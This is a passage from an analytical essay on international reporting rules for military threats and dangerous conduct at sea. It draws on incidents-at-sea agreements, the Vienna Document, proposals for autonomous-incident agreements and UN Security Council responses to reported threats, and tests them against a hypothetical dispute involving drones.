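The analogy also fails because the evidence differs. Engineers can judge from temperature and pressure whether a reactor is likely to release radiation, but there are no comparable readings for a minister's intentions. Neighbouring countries can detect fallout themselves, so a government gains little by hiding a large accident, whereas Meland could hide its software error in (d) for years.

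Even so, (d) is the event that most resembles a nuclear accident, because something has gone wrong inside one country's systems, nobody intended it, and the neighbours may suffer. Reporting it would not require anyone to decide whether a threat was sincere. The nuclear precedent supports reporting (d) in principle, but its exception for weapons would let Meland decide whether to report, much as the force-only rule does.

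### The minister's warning

Event (a) is the hardest for the broad position because the force-only and conduct-based rules both leave it out. Legally, it is a strong case. The minister explicitly promised to use force. The warning mentions "any ship" rather than Meland, but Meland is the only other party to the dispute, so the context makes the target clear, as it does with India's nuclear doctrine. Corvia evidently has the drones. Crossing a disputed line is not an armed attack, so the strikes would be hard to justify as self-defence, especially if the ship was a fishing boat.

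There are real cases like this one. In the mid-1990s the Turkish parliament authorised its government to use military and other means if Greece extended its territorial waters in the Aegean, and Greece called this a violation of Article 2(4), according to Kleczkowska. In 2000 the Surinamese navy ordered an oil rig working under a Guyanese licence to leave a disputed part of the sea. An arbitral tribunal held in 2007 that this was an unlawful threat of force. Courts can identify threats at sea, but too slowly to help in a crisis.

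The benefit of a report about (a) is much less clear. If Corvia had to file it, Corvia would be either repeating its threat or admitting to a breach of the Charter. If Meland filed it, Corvia would learn nothing, and Meland can already inform other governments by complaining to the Security Council. A compulsory rule might make such reports less hostile, since Meland could say it was only following procedure. That benefit would disappear if governments reported their rivals' speeches and overlooked those of their allies, which seems likely.

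After the minister's warning, Meland would very much like to know whether Corvia's drones can fire without a further order. With an ordinary threat, a minister can still back down when a ship crosses the line. But if Corvia has already set its drones to attack, the ship may be hit before any minister has reconsidered. A report about the speech would not settle the question, because Corvia has a reason to say that the drones are armed and ready even if they are not. A rule could instead require Corvia to report when it authorizes its drones to fire, regardless of what the minister says, and ideally in a form that others could check.

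## The middle position: report dangerous conduct, not words

Under the middle position, governments would report what armed forces do but not what ministers say. The trigger is conduct that another state could mistake for an attack or the start of one, whether or not anyone intended that. Of the five events at sea, only the minister's warning would go unreported.

Since the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have had agreements that list dangerous military conduct, and other states have adopted similar rules. The negotiators mainly wanted to stop this conduct, so the duties to report it are often brief. The negotiators also were not choosing between threats and force as triggers for reports, so supporters of the middle position have to use the lists for a new purpose.

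### Mock attacks and close passes

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American warship USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, and the bomber's whole crew died. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, places the crash at the end of nearly ten years of low passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks between the two navies. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It requires ships to stay well clear of each other, avoid hindering the other side's formations, and keep a safe distance when watching the other side. Neither ships nor aircraft may simulate attacks. Ships also may not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges, and aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

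The ban on simulated attacks is the closest thing to the trigger that the middle position needs. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, summarises it as a ban on aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes. The crew of the targeted ship can't tell from an aimed missile launcher whether the other captain is practising, bullying or about to fire. Other parts of the agreement are less precise. They set general rules of conduct instead of fixed distances, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* explains, so two captains may disagree about what "well clear" means. The navies exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and review the agreement every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

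The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries adopted in 2014, contains a similar list for the Pacific. Under the Code, navies should keep a safe distance and generally avoid simulated attacks, firing rockets or weapons near ships they meet, illuminating bridges and cockpits, and aerobatics. Its examples of simulated attacks include aiming fire-control radar, as Corvia's vessel does in (c). But Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* notes that the Code is not binding and does not apply to coastguards. The second gap is serious because Corvia could avoid a rule written only for navies by giving the uncrewed vessel to its coastguard. Pedrozo found that between 2005 and 2009 China's civilian maritime agencies, rather than its navy, carried out most of the harassment of American ships and aircraft near the Chinese coast.

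The United States and the Soviet Union made a broader agreement in 1989, which does cover the US Coast Guard and the Soviet border troops. The text, which appears in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), applies to forces operating near each other in peacetime and lists four activities:

- entering the other side's territory unintentionally or because of circumstances beyond their control
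- using a laser in a way that could harm the other side's personnel or equipment
- hampering the other side's forces, in a way that could cause harm, inside a "Special Caution Area" that both governments have agreed to designate
- interfering with the other side's command networks in a way that could cause harm

The last three must be reported if the conduct *could* cause harm. The OECD's definition of a hazard uses almost the same test, but here the test applies only to a few named activities, so a government would not have to report buying a drone.

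The 1989 agreement also provides for both immediate and later communication. Commanders of ships, aircraft and ground units can talk directly on radio frequencies listed in an annex. If a crew believes that the other side is using a dangerous laser, it must immediately try to contact the other side, which must investigate and stop using the laser if it could do harm. The heads of the two armed forces then exchange information about the episode through defence attachés. A similar arrangement would suit the radar lock. The frigate's captain could call the Corvian navy at once and leave the written report for the following week.

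Officials said at the time that the 1989 agreement covered only unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. In practice, a crew that detects a laser or jamming doesn't have to judge intent before contacting the other side. It can find out later whether the act was deliberate.

### Launches, exercises and unexplained movements

Some military conduct is so alarming that governments announce it in advance. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, directly linked offices in the two capitals. A 1989 agreement requires each side to announce one major strategic forces exercise involving heavy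 bombers every year.

Corvia could give the same kind of notice for its swarm exercise in (b). Meland would still worry that the exercise was cover for an attack, but it would know when and where to expect the drones, and could tell if they turned up somewhere else.

The closest precedent for reporting the false alert in (d) is a 1971 agreement in which the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately if their early-warning systems detected unidentified objects and this created a risk of nuclear war. They therefore accepted that a state may have to report something it has seen only on its own screens. But the duty covered only nuclear danger, and an unidentified object is less embarrassing to report than a fault in one's own software.

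The Vienna Document of 2011 instead lets a worried neighbour start the process. It is a set of military transparency rules for the members of the OSCE, the security organisation to which the United States, Russia and nearly all European countries belong. A member can demand that another explain any militarily significant activity that is unusual, unscheduled and outside its forces' normal peacetime locations. The other state has 48 hours to reply, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can ask for a meeting. Ukraine used the procedure in February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded. Under a separate procedure for hazardous military incidents, the state whose forces were involved should supply information to the others.

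Under a rule like this, Meland would only have to say that the swarm exercise was unusual and had caused it concern, not prove that the exercise was a threat. A two-day deadline is reasonable for an exercise or a troop build-up but useless for a radar lock.

### How much the agreements helped

Two years after the 1972 agreement took effect, incidents between the American and Soviet navies had fallen from 100 a year to 40. Pedrozo takes these figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. Pedrozo also gives the agreement some of the credit for the absence of serious incidents in 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War.

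This evidence is encouraging but weak. In 1972 the two governments also signed their first agreements to limit strategic weapons, and their captains may have become more careful because relations were improving. There was no similar pair of hostile navies without an agreement to compare them with. The count also depends on what officers reported. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its forces that they were underreporting incidents with Russia, although the agreement requires reports, and that this weakened the American position at the annual consultations. If officers also underreported incidents in 1974, the actual number may have fallen less than the count did.

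Pedrozo writes that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with 40 incidents a year. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, concludes more cautiously that collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less severe but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped American ones in the Black Sea. In 2016 Russian aircraft buzzed an American destroyer, and a Russian fighter did a barrel roll around a reconnaissance plane. The naval historian David Winkler, writing in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) after 44 years of the agreement, still considered these "rare hiccups" in a successful agreement. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records that the two navies were still holding their annual review in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

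Even if the agreement caused the fall, the reports may have contributed little. The navies had also promised to stop simulating attacks, and that promise alone might have been enough. The figures are therefore better evidence for rules about conduct than for reporting it.

Unlike Corvia and Meland, the American and Soviet navies also shared an interest in sailing freely around the world. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China in part because the Chinese and American governments disagree about what foreign warships may do off China's coast. Corvia would probably claim that the frigate was trespassing and that the radar lock was ordinary policing. The United States and China do have rules from 1998 and 2014 for encounters at sea and in the air, but their ships and aircraft have continued to have incidents.

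### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, an unarmed surveillance drone, over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *US Air Force MQ-9 camera footage* (2023), the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and struck its propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in international waters. The Russian government denied any contact. JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023) reports that Russia blamed the drone's "abrupt maneuvering" and said it had entered airspace Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023) describes the incident as the first direct physical contact between the two armed forces since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

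Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighters would have broken the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had had a crew. That agreement defines aircraft as manned, so it doesn't cover drones. The 1989 agreement refers to "any military aircraft", which seems to include drones, but it covers harassing an aircraft over the open sea only if the governments have made the area a Special Caution Area. So neither agreement clearly covered the collision, which most people would consider dangerous.

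Kahn (2023) notes in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* that people directed the Reaper's every move, including the final crash, so this was not an AI case. The same gap would exist for an autonomous drone, however, and with nobody directing the drone, there would be more room to dispute what it had done to provoke the fighters.

The fighters harassed the drone for nearly half an hour before the collision, so a trigger based on conduct could have led to a call at the first close pass or fuel dump, while the drone was still flying. A force-only rule would not have required a report until after the collision, and perhaps not even then. Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law* considers two ways Russia may have broken the law, and only one is an unlawful use of force. The other is a failure to fly with due regard for other aircraft.

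A call would probably not have saved the drone. The Russian government gave the two pilots medals after the collision, and CNAS doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented it, since a state that wants to break such an agreement can do so.

Newer agreements have similar gaps. Shugart, a former submarine officer who works with CNAS, finds that the definitions in the 2014 agreement between the United States and China appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The agreement has guidance against shining lasers at people, but none about blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The Code for Unplanned Encounters' definition of warships also excludes uncrewed vessels, so a captain following the code would have no agreed way to communicate with one.

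### Versions for AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave around other countries' forces, mainly at sea and in the air. Governments could also share information about plans to send such systems into disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult each other about incidents, possibly over a real-time hotline. Horowitz and Scharre offered this as an idea for discussion rather than a finished recommendation and did not say which incidents a government would have to report.

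Horowitz and Scharre compare autonomous craft to the warships and privateers of earlier centuries, which were out of contact with their governments for months. European states dealt with this through prize law, which set rules for which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and how to treat a captured crew. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the best rules are those a state has no interest in breaking, such as a declaration that an autonomous ship will fire only if fired upon. If every navy adopted this rule, none would gain by shooting first at a drone unless it wanted a fight.

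Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and governments abandoned the rules. If a reporting duty forced Corvia to reveal where its drones were hidden, Corvia might abandon that duty too.

Kahn called for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in 2023, modelled on the naval rules of the 1970s. The charity Founders Pledge gave the think tank CNAS $100,000 to explore the idea, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. CNAS's 2024 report on uncrewed systems is more modest than Kahn's proposal. It recommends that the United States first declare that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft, then negotiate small changes with China, and only later attempt a fuller agreement. It also proposes that governments create a way to tell each other that they have lost control of an uncrewed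 system. This would fit the middle position well, because loss of control is an event with a time and a place, and the owner is usually the first to know.

CNAS tested its ideas in a tabletop exercise, in which experts played out an imaginary crisis. Breaking Defense reported that they concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China refused or cheated. The exercise also suggested that both sides might set such rules aside in a full-blown crisis. It shows how some experts think the rules would work, but it can't show how the Chinese navy would behave.

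The European version comes from *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025). Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE, would use the Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous incidents when military AI goes wrong. The main example is a drone whose navigation software fails, so that it flies into the airspace of a hostile neighbour, which may think the flight is deliberate. Under the procedure, the drone's owner would explain what had happened through an existing contact point, and the neighbour could ask for clarification. Miotto also suggests a shared record of such incidents, listing the place, the type of weapon and what went wrong, such as a misidentified target.

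Russian jamming has already diverted Ukrainian drones into the airspace of the Baltic states. Just Security explains that Russia's intent matters only under legal rules that make intent part of the breach. A reporting rule could likewise cover every stray military drone, regardless of intent. The drone's owner would report the crossing, and the governments could argue afterwards about who was to blame.

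Miotto thinks OSCE members are unlikely to update the Vienna Document soon, because the war in Ukraine has destroyed too much trust, and recommends voluntary measures instead. The document leaves out warships, so even an updated version might not cover Corvia's uncrewed vessel.

### Conduct can be a message too

A radar lock may be a mistake, but it may also be Corvia's way of telling Meland to back off. Governments can use ships and aircraft to make threats they would rather not put into words. If they value this freedom, they may resist a rule about conduct as strongly as a rule about speeches. Shugart thinks drones are especially useful for such pressure, because a state can destroy one without killing anybody. That would let two governments show resolve and still step back.

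The 1972 agreement is a partial answer. Simulated attacks are rarely accidental, so when the two navies banned them, they gave up one way of sending messages. They kept many others, including exercises and deployments. A reporting rule would demand less than that ban, because Corvia could still lock its radar on the frigate if it then reported doing so.

A report might even make a deliberate signal clearer. Horowitz and Scharre point out that when an autonomous system opens fire, the other side may not know whether any leader intended it. If Corvia's navy did order the radar lock, it could say so in the report. The greater danger is that Corvia would order the lock and then blame the software. Meland could not disprove the excuse. But if Corvia used it often, it would be admitting that it keeps sending out armed vessels it can't control, which would give Meland a good reason to demand their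 withdrawal.

### What outsiders can see

CNAS concludes that outsiders can't easily verify which rules a craft follows for opening fire, or whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled. They can often check where it is, how fast it is moving, what markings it carries, what it broadcasts and whether it behaves properly in routine encounters, and they can sometimes see its weapons. A duty to report new firing instructions would therefore depend on trust between Corvia and Meland, which have very little.

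For the radar lock and the sinking, hidden software is a smaller problem than it seems. Horowitz and Scharre argue that other states can observe what an autonomous system does even if they can't inspect its code. Meland can record the radar beam whether a person or a program aimed it. Miotto similarly concentrates on military hardware, partly because nobody yet knows how to test military AI reliably and governments will not reveal its weaknesses.

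Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states could mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals. This would help only if states had good reasons to be honest. Corvia might mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to make Melandian captains more nervous about approaching it.

The objection is much stronger for (d). Corvia has to take Meland's word that software caused the alert, and the rule would miss any false alarm that did not lead forces to move. It would also miss most mistakes by AI tools in headquarters, including targeting and planning software. Miotto's shared record could include such mistakes if governments volunteered them, but few probably would if Miotto is right about secrecy.

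### A nuclear threat with nothing moving

Suppose Corvia had nuclear weapons and its minister threatened to use them against Meland. If no bomber left its base and no missile unit moved, the middle position would not require a report, even though the threat might be the most dangerous event of the year.

Supporters could reply that a government preparing to carry out the threat would usually have to do something visible. That is less true of a government with nuclear-armed submarines, which are meant to stay hidden and may already be within range of their targets. A purely verbal nuclear threat can therefore be credible, and the broad rule handles this case better.

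States can deal with such threats without reporting every menacing speech. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to begin urgent consultations whenever relations between them, or with other countries, appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. Words alone could trigger those consultations if they appeared to create that risk. Corvia and Meland could adopt a similar clause and keep their reporting rule limited to conduct. Each government would still have to decide for itself when the risk existed.

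## What the United Nations has done when states reported threats

In September 1948 the government of Hyderabad, a princely state that wanted to stay independent of India, reported that India was threatening it with force. On 13 September it informed the UN Secretary-General that the Indian invasion had begun. Governments have sent the United Nations many reports of threats since then. These reports are the closest thing we have to a test of the broad position, that threats and signals should trigger reports, although they were not about AI and went to a political body instead of a crisis hotline.

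### Which threats count

Kleczkowska based her 2023 book on cases like this one. She wanted the views of governments, not legal scholars, so she examined an act only if a state or an international organisation had called it a threat of force or used a similar phrase, such as "threat to invade" or "threat of bombardment". Most of the complaints came from the target. In December 1998, for example, Eritrea wrote to the Security Council that Ethiopia was "once again beating the war drums". In other cases the threatening state itself called the act a threat, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003, or a third state did, as when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia objected to the ultimatum that Britain and France gave Egypt in 1956.

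This method keeps the author's idea of a threat out of the selection, but it finds only complaints, so it misses threats that frightened a government into silence and those that both sides treated as normal. It would pick up Meland's false alert in (d) only if Meland had accused Corvia before finding the fault in its software.

Sturchler had examined similar material in 2007. The summary of his eighth chapter, *Findings and conclusions*, lists four kinds of evidence: the history of the ban on threats, its place in the Charter, court cases, and what states have done since 1945.

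### What states asked for

If the Security Council decides that a threat of force is also a threat to the peace, it can demand that troops withdraw, impose sanctions or authorise military action. Without that finding, it can still investigate a dispute and recommend a way to settle it.

Kleczkowska found that states rarely ask for any of this. Some only want to inform the Council. In 1987 Libya requested nothing when it told the Council's president that the United States had threatened it over claims that Libya was supplying mines to Iran. Other states ask the UN to circulate their letter to its members, or ask the Council to meet, condemn the threat or protect them.

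The more ambitious requests are usually vague. Cyprus asked the Council for "appropriate measures" against Turkey in 1964, and Jordan asked for "more effective measures" against Israel in 1968. Ghana was more specific in 1980, when it proposed that the Council consider sanctions against South Africa. None of these governments named the power it wanted the Council to use.

In October 1957, Syria made one of the few precise requests when it asked the General Assembly to send a commission to investigate the situation on its border with Turkey. The American representative objected that a really urgent threat belonged in the Security Council. Syria replied that the Cold War often hampered the Council's work, and that it wanted an investigation so that the UN could decide.

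Governments may ask the Council for little because they don't expect it to do much. It may also be that many of them mainly want the letter on file, where allies can see it and they can cite it later if war breaks out. If so, a letter hasn't necessarily failed when the Council doesn't respond.

### What they got

Usually the UN circulated the state's letter and the Security Council did nothing more. According to Kleczkowska, the Council rarely agrees to meet about a threat alone, and when it does debate a threat, the states involved normally have other disputes too. She found no case in which the Council had used its powers of peaceful settlement to resolve a dispute over threats. Writing in 2023, she also repeats Sturchler's 2007 finding that the Council had never imposed or explicitly authorised sanctions in response to a threat of force.

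The International Court of Justice has also been reluctant to rule on threats. Costa Rica told the court that Nicaragua's president had threatened to use the army on Costa Rican territory. In 2015 the court ruled that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty, and said the court therefore did not need to decide whether there had been an unlawful threat.

Kleczkowska cites two resolutions as rare examples of the UN Security Council addressing threats separately from force. Both concern Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence. In *Resolution 326 (1973)*, the Council condemned "acts of provocation and harassment" against Zambia, including military threats and an economic blockade. It used almost the same words about Botswana in *Resolution 403 (1977)*.

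Neither resolution is a clear example of the Council responding to threats alone, because in both cases it was responding to violence and mentioned the threats as well. In the resolution on Zambia, the Council expressed its grief at the loss of life there, and in the one on Botswana it condemned threats in the same sentence as attacks, murder, arson and kidnapping. Kleczkowska notes that Zambia's letter to the Council had not specifically mentioned threats of force, and that Botswana's had not mentioned them at all.

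The Security Council did follow up both resolutions by setting up missions. In March 1973, five weeks after the first resolution, it recorded in *Resolution 328 (1973)* that South Africa was still refusing to withdraw its forces. In May 1977, according to *Resolution 406 (1977)*, Botswana's foreign minister told the Council that attacks and provocations were continuing.

The Council's statement of October 2005 on Ethiopia and Eritrea is closer to a response to a threat. That March, Ethiopia was massing troops towards the buffer zone between the two countries. Ethiopia said it was reorganising its army, and Eritrea called the move provocative. In the October statement, the Council's president, speaking for all its members, called on both governments to refrain from "any threat of use of force against each other". The Council did not say whose account was right.

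Corvia's swarm exercise in (b) would probably lead to the same kind of argument, and Meland could not tell from a request that both sides show restraint whether to expect an attack. The statement also came roughly seven months after the troop movements, in a year when three shooting incidents had already caused casualties.

The General Assembly has condemned threats more plainly. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and then threatened to attack nuclear sites again if it thought this necessary. Kleczkowska reports that the Assembly responded to these threats four years in a row. In Resolution 36/27 of 1981 it warned Israel to stop making them, and in Resolution 37/18 it demanded that Israel withdraw them. In Resolution 38/9 it declared that any threat to attack nuclear facilities, in Iraq or elsewhere, violated the Charter, and it repeated this in Resolution 39/14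 of 1984. But the Assembly cannot bind states, and Israel probably did not comply, since the Assembly repeated its demand. The Assembly also acted only after Israel had carried out an attack.

### Threats that the Council used

Sometimes the Council has benefited from a threat. In October 1998 NATO threatened to bomb Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province. Within days Yugoslavia agreed to admit international monitors and allow surveillance flights. Russia wanted NATO to cancel its order for air strikes, and China argued that the threat violated the Charter. But on 24 October the Council endorsed the agreements in Resolution 1203, as Roscini notes. The American representative told the Council that a credible threat of force had been "key" to achieving them.

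NATO next threatened Yugoslavia to make it sign the Rambouillet Accords, which would have given Kosovo self-government. Yugoslavia reported the threats, and on 20 March 1999 it asked the Council to protect it from an attack. NATO started bombing on 24 March and continued until 9 June. The next day the Council adopted Resolution 1244, telling the new international administration in Kosovo to take account of the accords that Yugoslavia had refused to sign. Kleczkowska points out that the Council did not ask whether NATO had acted legally.

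Yugoslavia reported NATO's threat to the Security Council. Three of the Council's five permanent members belonged to NATO, and any of them could have vetoed a condemnation.

The Council behaved similarly over Iraq. In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, it noted that Iraq had broken its international obligations but did not mention the American and British threats to use force. Nigel White, whom Kleczkowska quotes, thinks the Council took advantage of the threats without endorsing them, and that its later failure to authorise an invasion could count as a rejection. François Dubuisson and Anne Lagerwall argue that the Council itself threatened Iraq by warning of "serious consequences". Kleczkowska rejects this because she finds no support for it in the resolution or in what governments said before they voted.

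She calls the Council's silence in both crises an "ignominious failure", though she accepts that a condemnation would have damaged long efforts to resolve them. White also observes that governments which opposed the war were content for weapons inspections in Iraq to continue, although only the threat had made them possible. A government that benefits from a threat has little reason to act on a report about it, even if another state made the threat.

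### South Africa in 1986 and Iraq in 1994

Roscini calls it a "common misconception" that condemnations of threats have been rare. He and Kleczkowska disagree partly because he counts protests by the targets, other states and regional organisations, while her claim is mainly about the Security Council. Even so, two Council resolutions are hard to reconcile with her claim.

On 19 December 1985 Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa, asked the Secretary-General to help stop South Africa's "threatened and planned armed attack". By the end of the year the Council had unanimously adopted *Resolution 580 (1985)*, which condemned South African aggression against Lesotho and asked the Secretary-General to station one or two civilians in Lesotho's capital to keep him informed.

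Six weeks later, in *Resolution 581 (1986)*, the Council strongly condemned South Africa for "recent threats to perpetrate acts of aggression" against its neighbours. It asked other states to put pressure on South Africa but imposed no sanctions. It also asked the Secretary-General to monitor developments related to the threats and to report "as the situation demands". This is probably the best UN precedent for the broad position, because the Council asked for monitoring and reporting of the threats themselves. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and Britain and the United States abstained, according to the Council's voting record.

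The Iraqi case began on 6 October 1994, when Kuwait wrote to the Council about a hostile statement from Iraq's leadership. Kleczkowska reports that Iraq had recently gathered between 40,000 and 50,000 soldiers near Kuwait. The Council responded with a statement on 8 October. A week later, in *Resolution 949 (1994)*, it unanimously condemned the deployments and demanded that Iraq withdraw the units and never again use its forces to threaten its neighbours. These demands were binding because the Council was acting under Chapter VII of the Charter.

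So the Council can respond to a report of a threat within two days and issue binding orders within nine, but in both cases it had unusual reasons to act.

South Africa and Iraq had already done what they were threatening to do. In Resolution 581 the Council recalled five earlier resolutions condemning South African aggression against Angola, Botswana or Lesotho. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, and in the UN Security Council's *3438th Meeting* (1994) the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, said that many of the same Iraqi units had again assembled in precisely the same areas, with ammunition and supplies.

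The Council also already had resolutions on Iraq, including the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, so it could treat the deployment as a breach of obligations it was enforcing. No permanent member was willing to use its veto. Even Russia, which had just sent its foreign minister to Baghdad, voted in favour. It complained that the Council had not waited a few more hours for him to reach New York, and stressed that the text gave no justification for air strikes.

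The resolution can have done little to cause Iraq's retreat, because Iraq announced on 10 October, five days before the vote, that it would withdraw. By then the United States was sending forces to the Gulf, and at least 36,000 American troops were preparing to respond. Albright said that international "political and military reaction" had stopped Iraq. The Council's statement of 8 October was part of that reaction, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the troops.

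In the resolution, the Council condemned the troop movements but only took note of Kuwait's letter about the Iraqi statement. President Bill Clinton described the result more broadly, in his *Statement on United Nations Security Council Action on Iraq* (1994), as a condemnation of intimidation. Supporters of the middle position could reasonably cite this case, since the Council acted on what Iraq's army did. They could also quote Albright, who said that Iraq "must be judged by what it verifiably does, not by what it says". Supporters of the broad position can cite Resolution 581, in which the Council did condemn threats.

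Roscini gives more examples. In Resolution 186 (1964) the Council called on Turkey to refrain from threatening Cyprus, and in Resolution 573 (1985) it demanded that Israel stop threatening further aggression against Tunisia. In 2005 it issued statements condemning the Iranian president's call for Israel to be "wiped off the map". Together with the other cases and Resolution 411 (1977), in which the Council mentioned Rhodesian "attacks and threats" together, these make seven resolutions between 1964 and 1994 and a handful of statements. There may be others, but even twice as many seems "rare" for thirty years in which threats were a normal part of diplomacy.

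In six of the seven resolutions, the Council was dealing with a government that had already used force or was accused of using it. The exception is the resolution on Cyprus, which Turkey had threatened to invade but did not invade until 1974. If this pattern held, Meland's complaint about the minister's speech in (a) would probably be circulated as a UN document and lead to no Council action. The Council would be much more likely to act if Corvia had sunk one of Meland's boats the year before.

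### What the evidence leaves out

Nobody knows how many threats states have made since 1945, so nobody can say what share of them governments reported or what share of the reports led to action. In her 2023 book, Kleczkowska concludes that states do report threats and want international bodies to deal with them. But in *Prohibition of Threats of Force*, an article from the same year, she writes that states rarely submit complaints about specific threats. These statements could both be true if there are many complaints but far more threats.

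The article also collects other scholars' explanations for the silence. One is that intentions are hard to judge. Another is that if the threatening state attacks, the target complains about the attack instead of the threat, and if it doesn't, everyone is relieved and moves on.

The Council also often fails to act on the use of force, not only on threats. A permanent member can veto a resolution about either, as Russia did in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. Roscini argues that governments' reactions depend more on their political interests and on how things turn out than on whether the violation was a threat or a use of force. If he is right, the Council's inaction on threats mostly reflects its general failure to act.

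Quiet diplomacy is also missing from the evidence. An ambassador who reads a circulated letter may telephone the threatening government, which may then drop the matter without any public record. When this works, the threat looks like a bluff that nobody needed to report.

### Two opposite conclusions

Governments have reported threats to the UN for more than 75 years, and usually the only result is a letter published as a UN document. One could conclude that reporting threats is useless, and that a duty to report AI-enabled threats might only produce more letters.

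The evidence supports only the narrower claim that telling the Security Council about a threat seldom makes it act. A report between two navies has a different purpose. After the radar lock in (c), Meland would want Corvia to explain what its vessel was doing, and Corvia could answer without the Council having to agree on anything. We can learn very little from the UN record about whether such a report would work.

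The opposite conclusion is that states need a separate mechanism for threats because the Council does not deal with them. Sturchler's explanation of why threats stay neglected gives this some support. Lawyers interpret the ban on threats partly from governments' protests, but governments cannot protest convincingly until someone has established which threats are unlawful, so they stay quiet and the rule stays vague. A mechanism with a fixed list of triggers could break this circle. The Council's requests in 1985 and 1986 also suggest that monitoring threats need not be elaborate, since it thought one or two civilians would be enough for Lesotho.

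Whether a new mechanism would do better depends on why the Council does so little. A standard form and a deadline for replying might help a great deal if the Council fails to act because letters are vague and make no specific request. But if it fails to act because powerful governments find threats useful, as they did over Kosovo, those governments would ignore a new office too, or never agree to set it up. The record contains evidence for both causes, though vagueness seems less important because Yugoslavia's request in March 1999 was clear.

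To decide between the two conclusions, researchers would need a list of threats compiled from sources other than complaints, such as newspapers and military archives. For each threat, they could note who, if anyone, reported it, to whom, what they asked for and whether force followed. They could then compare reported threats with unreported ones, matching cases by things like troop numbers and whether the two states had fought before. Without matching, the comparison would mislead, because governments are more likely to report the threats that frighten them most, so reported threats might end in war more often even if reporting helped.

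They would also need to know what the recipients did. Diplomatic archives could show whether a letter led anyone to call the threatening government, offer mediation or change a military plan. If matched cases turned out the same with and without a report, and recipients had done nothing, the case for reporting threats would be very weak. If letters to the United Nations achieved nothing, but the same governments got useful answers through direct channels, that would be a good argument for a separate mechanism.

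Some of this work could start with the South African case, in which the Secretary-General had instructions to monitor the government's threats and report on them when necessary. Any reports he wrote could be checked against South Africa's later attacks to see whether his staff had been able to tell serious threats from bluster.

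## Whether international bodies respond more to violence than to warnings

Before sending a warning, a government would want to know whether anyone is likely to act on it and whether acting early helps. These questions are separate because an organisation that nearly always waits for violence might still do a lot of good on the rare occasions when it acts earlier. Most of the letters that governments have sent to the UN about threats led to nothing, but those are individual cases. Political scientists have counted the UN's responses across hundreds of disputes. Their data mostly concern the Security Council and civil wars, so they are only indirect evidence about a dispute between two navies.

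### What gets the Security Council's attention

The study closest to Corvia and Meland's situation is Beardsley and Schmidt's *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (2012), which uses data on more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002. It tests whether the UN puts the most effort into the crises that most endanger peace, as its Charter asks, or follows the private interests of the Security Council's five permanent members. Measures of a crisis's severity and potential to escalate predicted UN involvement significantly better than measures of those interests. This mildly supports reporting threats, because potential to escalate is a kind of warning. But the study groups severity with potential to escalate, so it doesn't show how the UN treats a crisis that is dangerous but not yet violent.

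Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, studied whether and how quickly 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 to the end of 2016 reached the UN Security Council's agenda. Any nine of the fifteen members can put a conflict on the agenda, and no permanent member can veto that, but just under 30% of the episodes reached it, and the average wait was more than three years. The Council discussed Libya six days after the 2011 uprising became an armed conflict, but took more than ten years to discuss the conflict in Uganda.

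To explain the differences, Binder and Golub estimated the hazard rate, the chance that a conflict not yet on the agenda reaches it at a given moment. An extra 212 civilian deaths in a year raised that chance by about 67%. Bordering a permanent member lowered it by 80%, and being allied with two or more permanent members lowered it by about 70%. On these estimates, roughly 640 extra civilian deaths in a year would offset the effect of bordering a permanent member.

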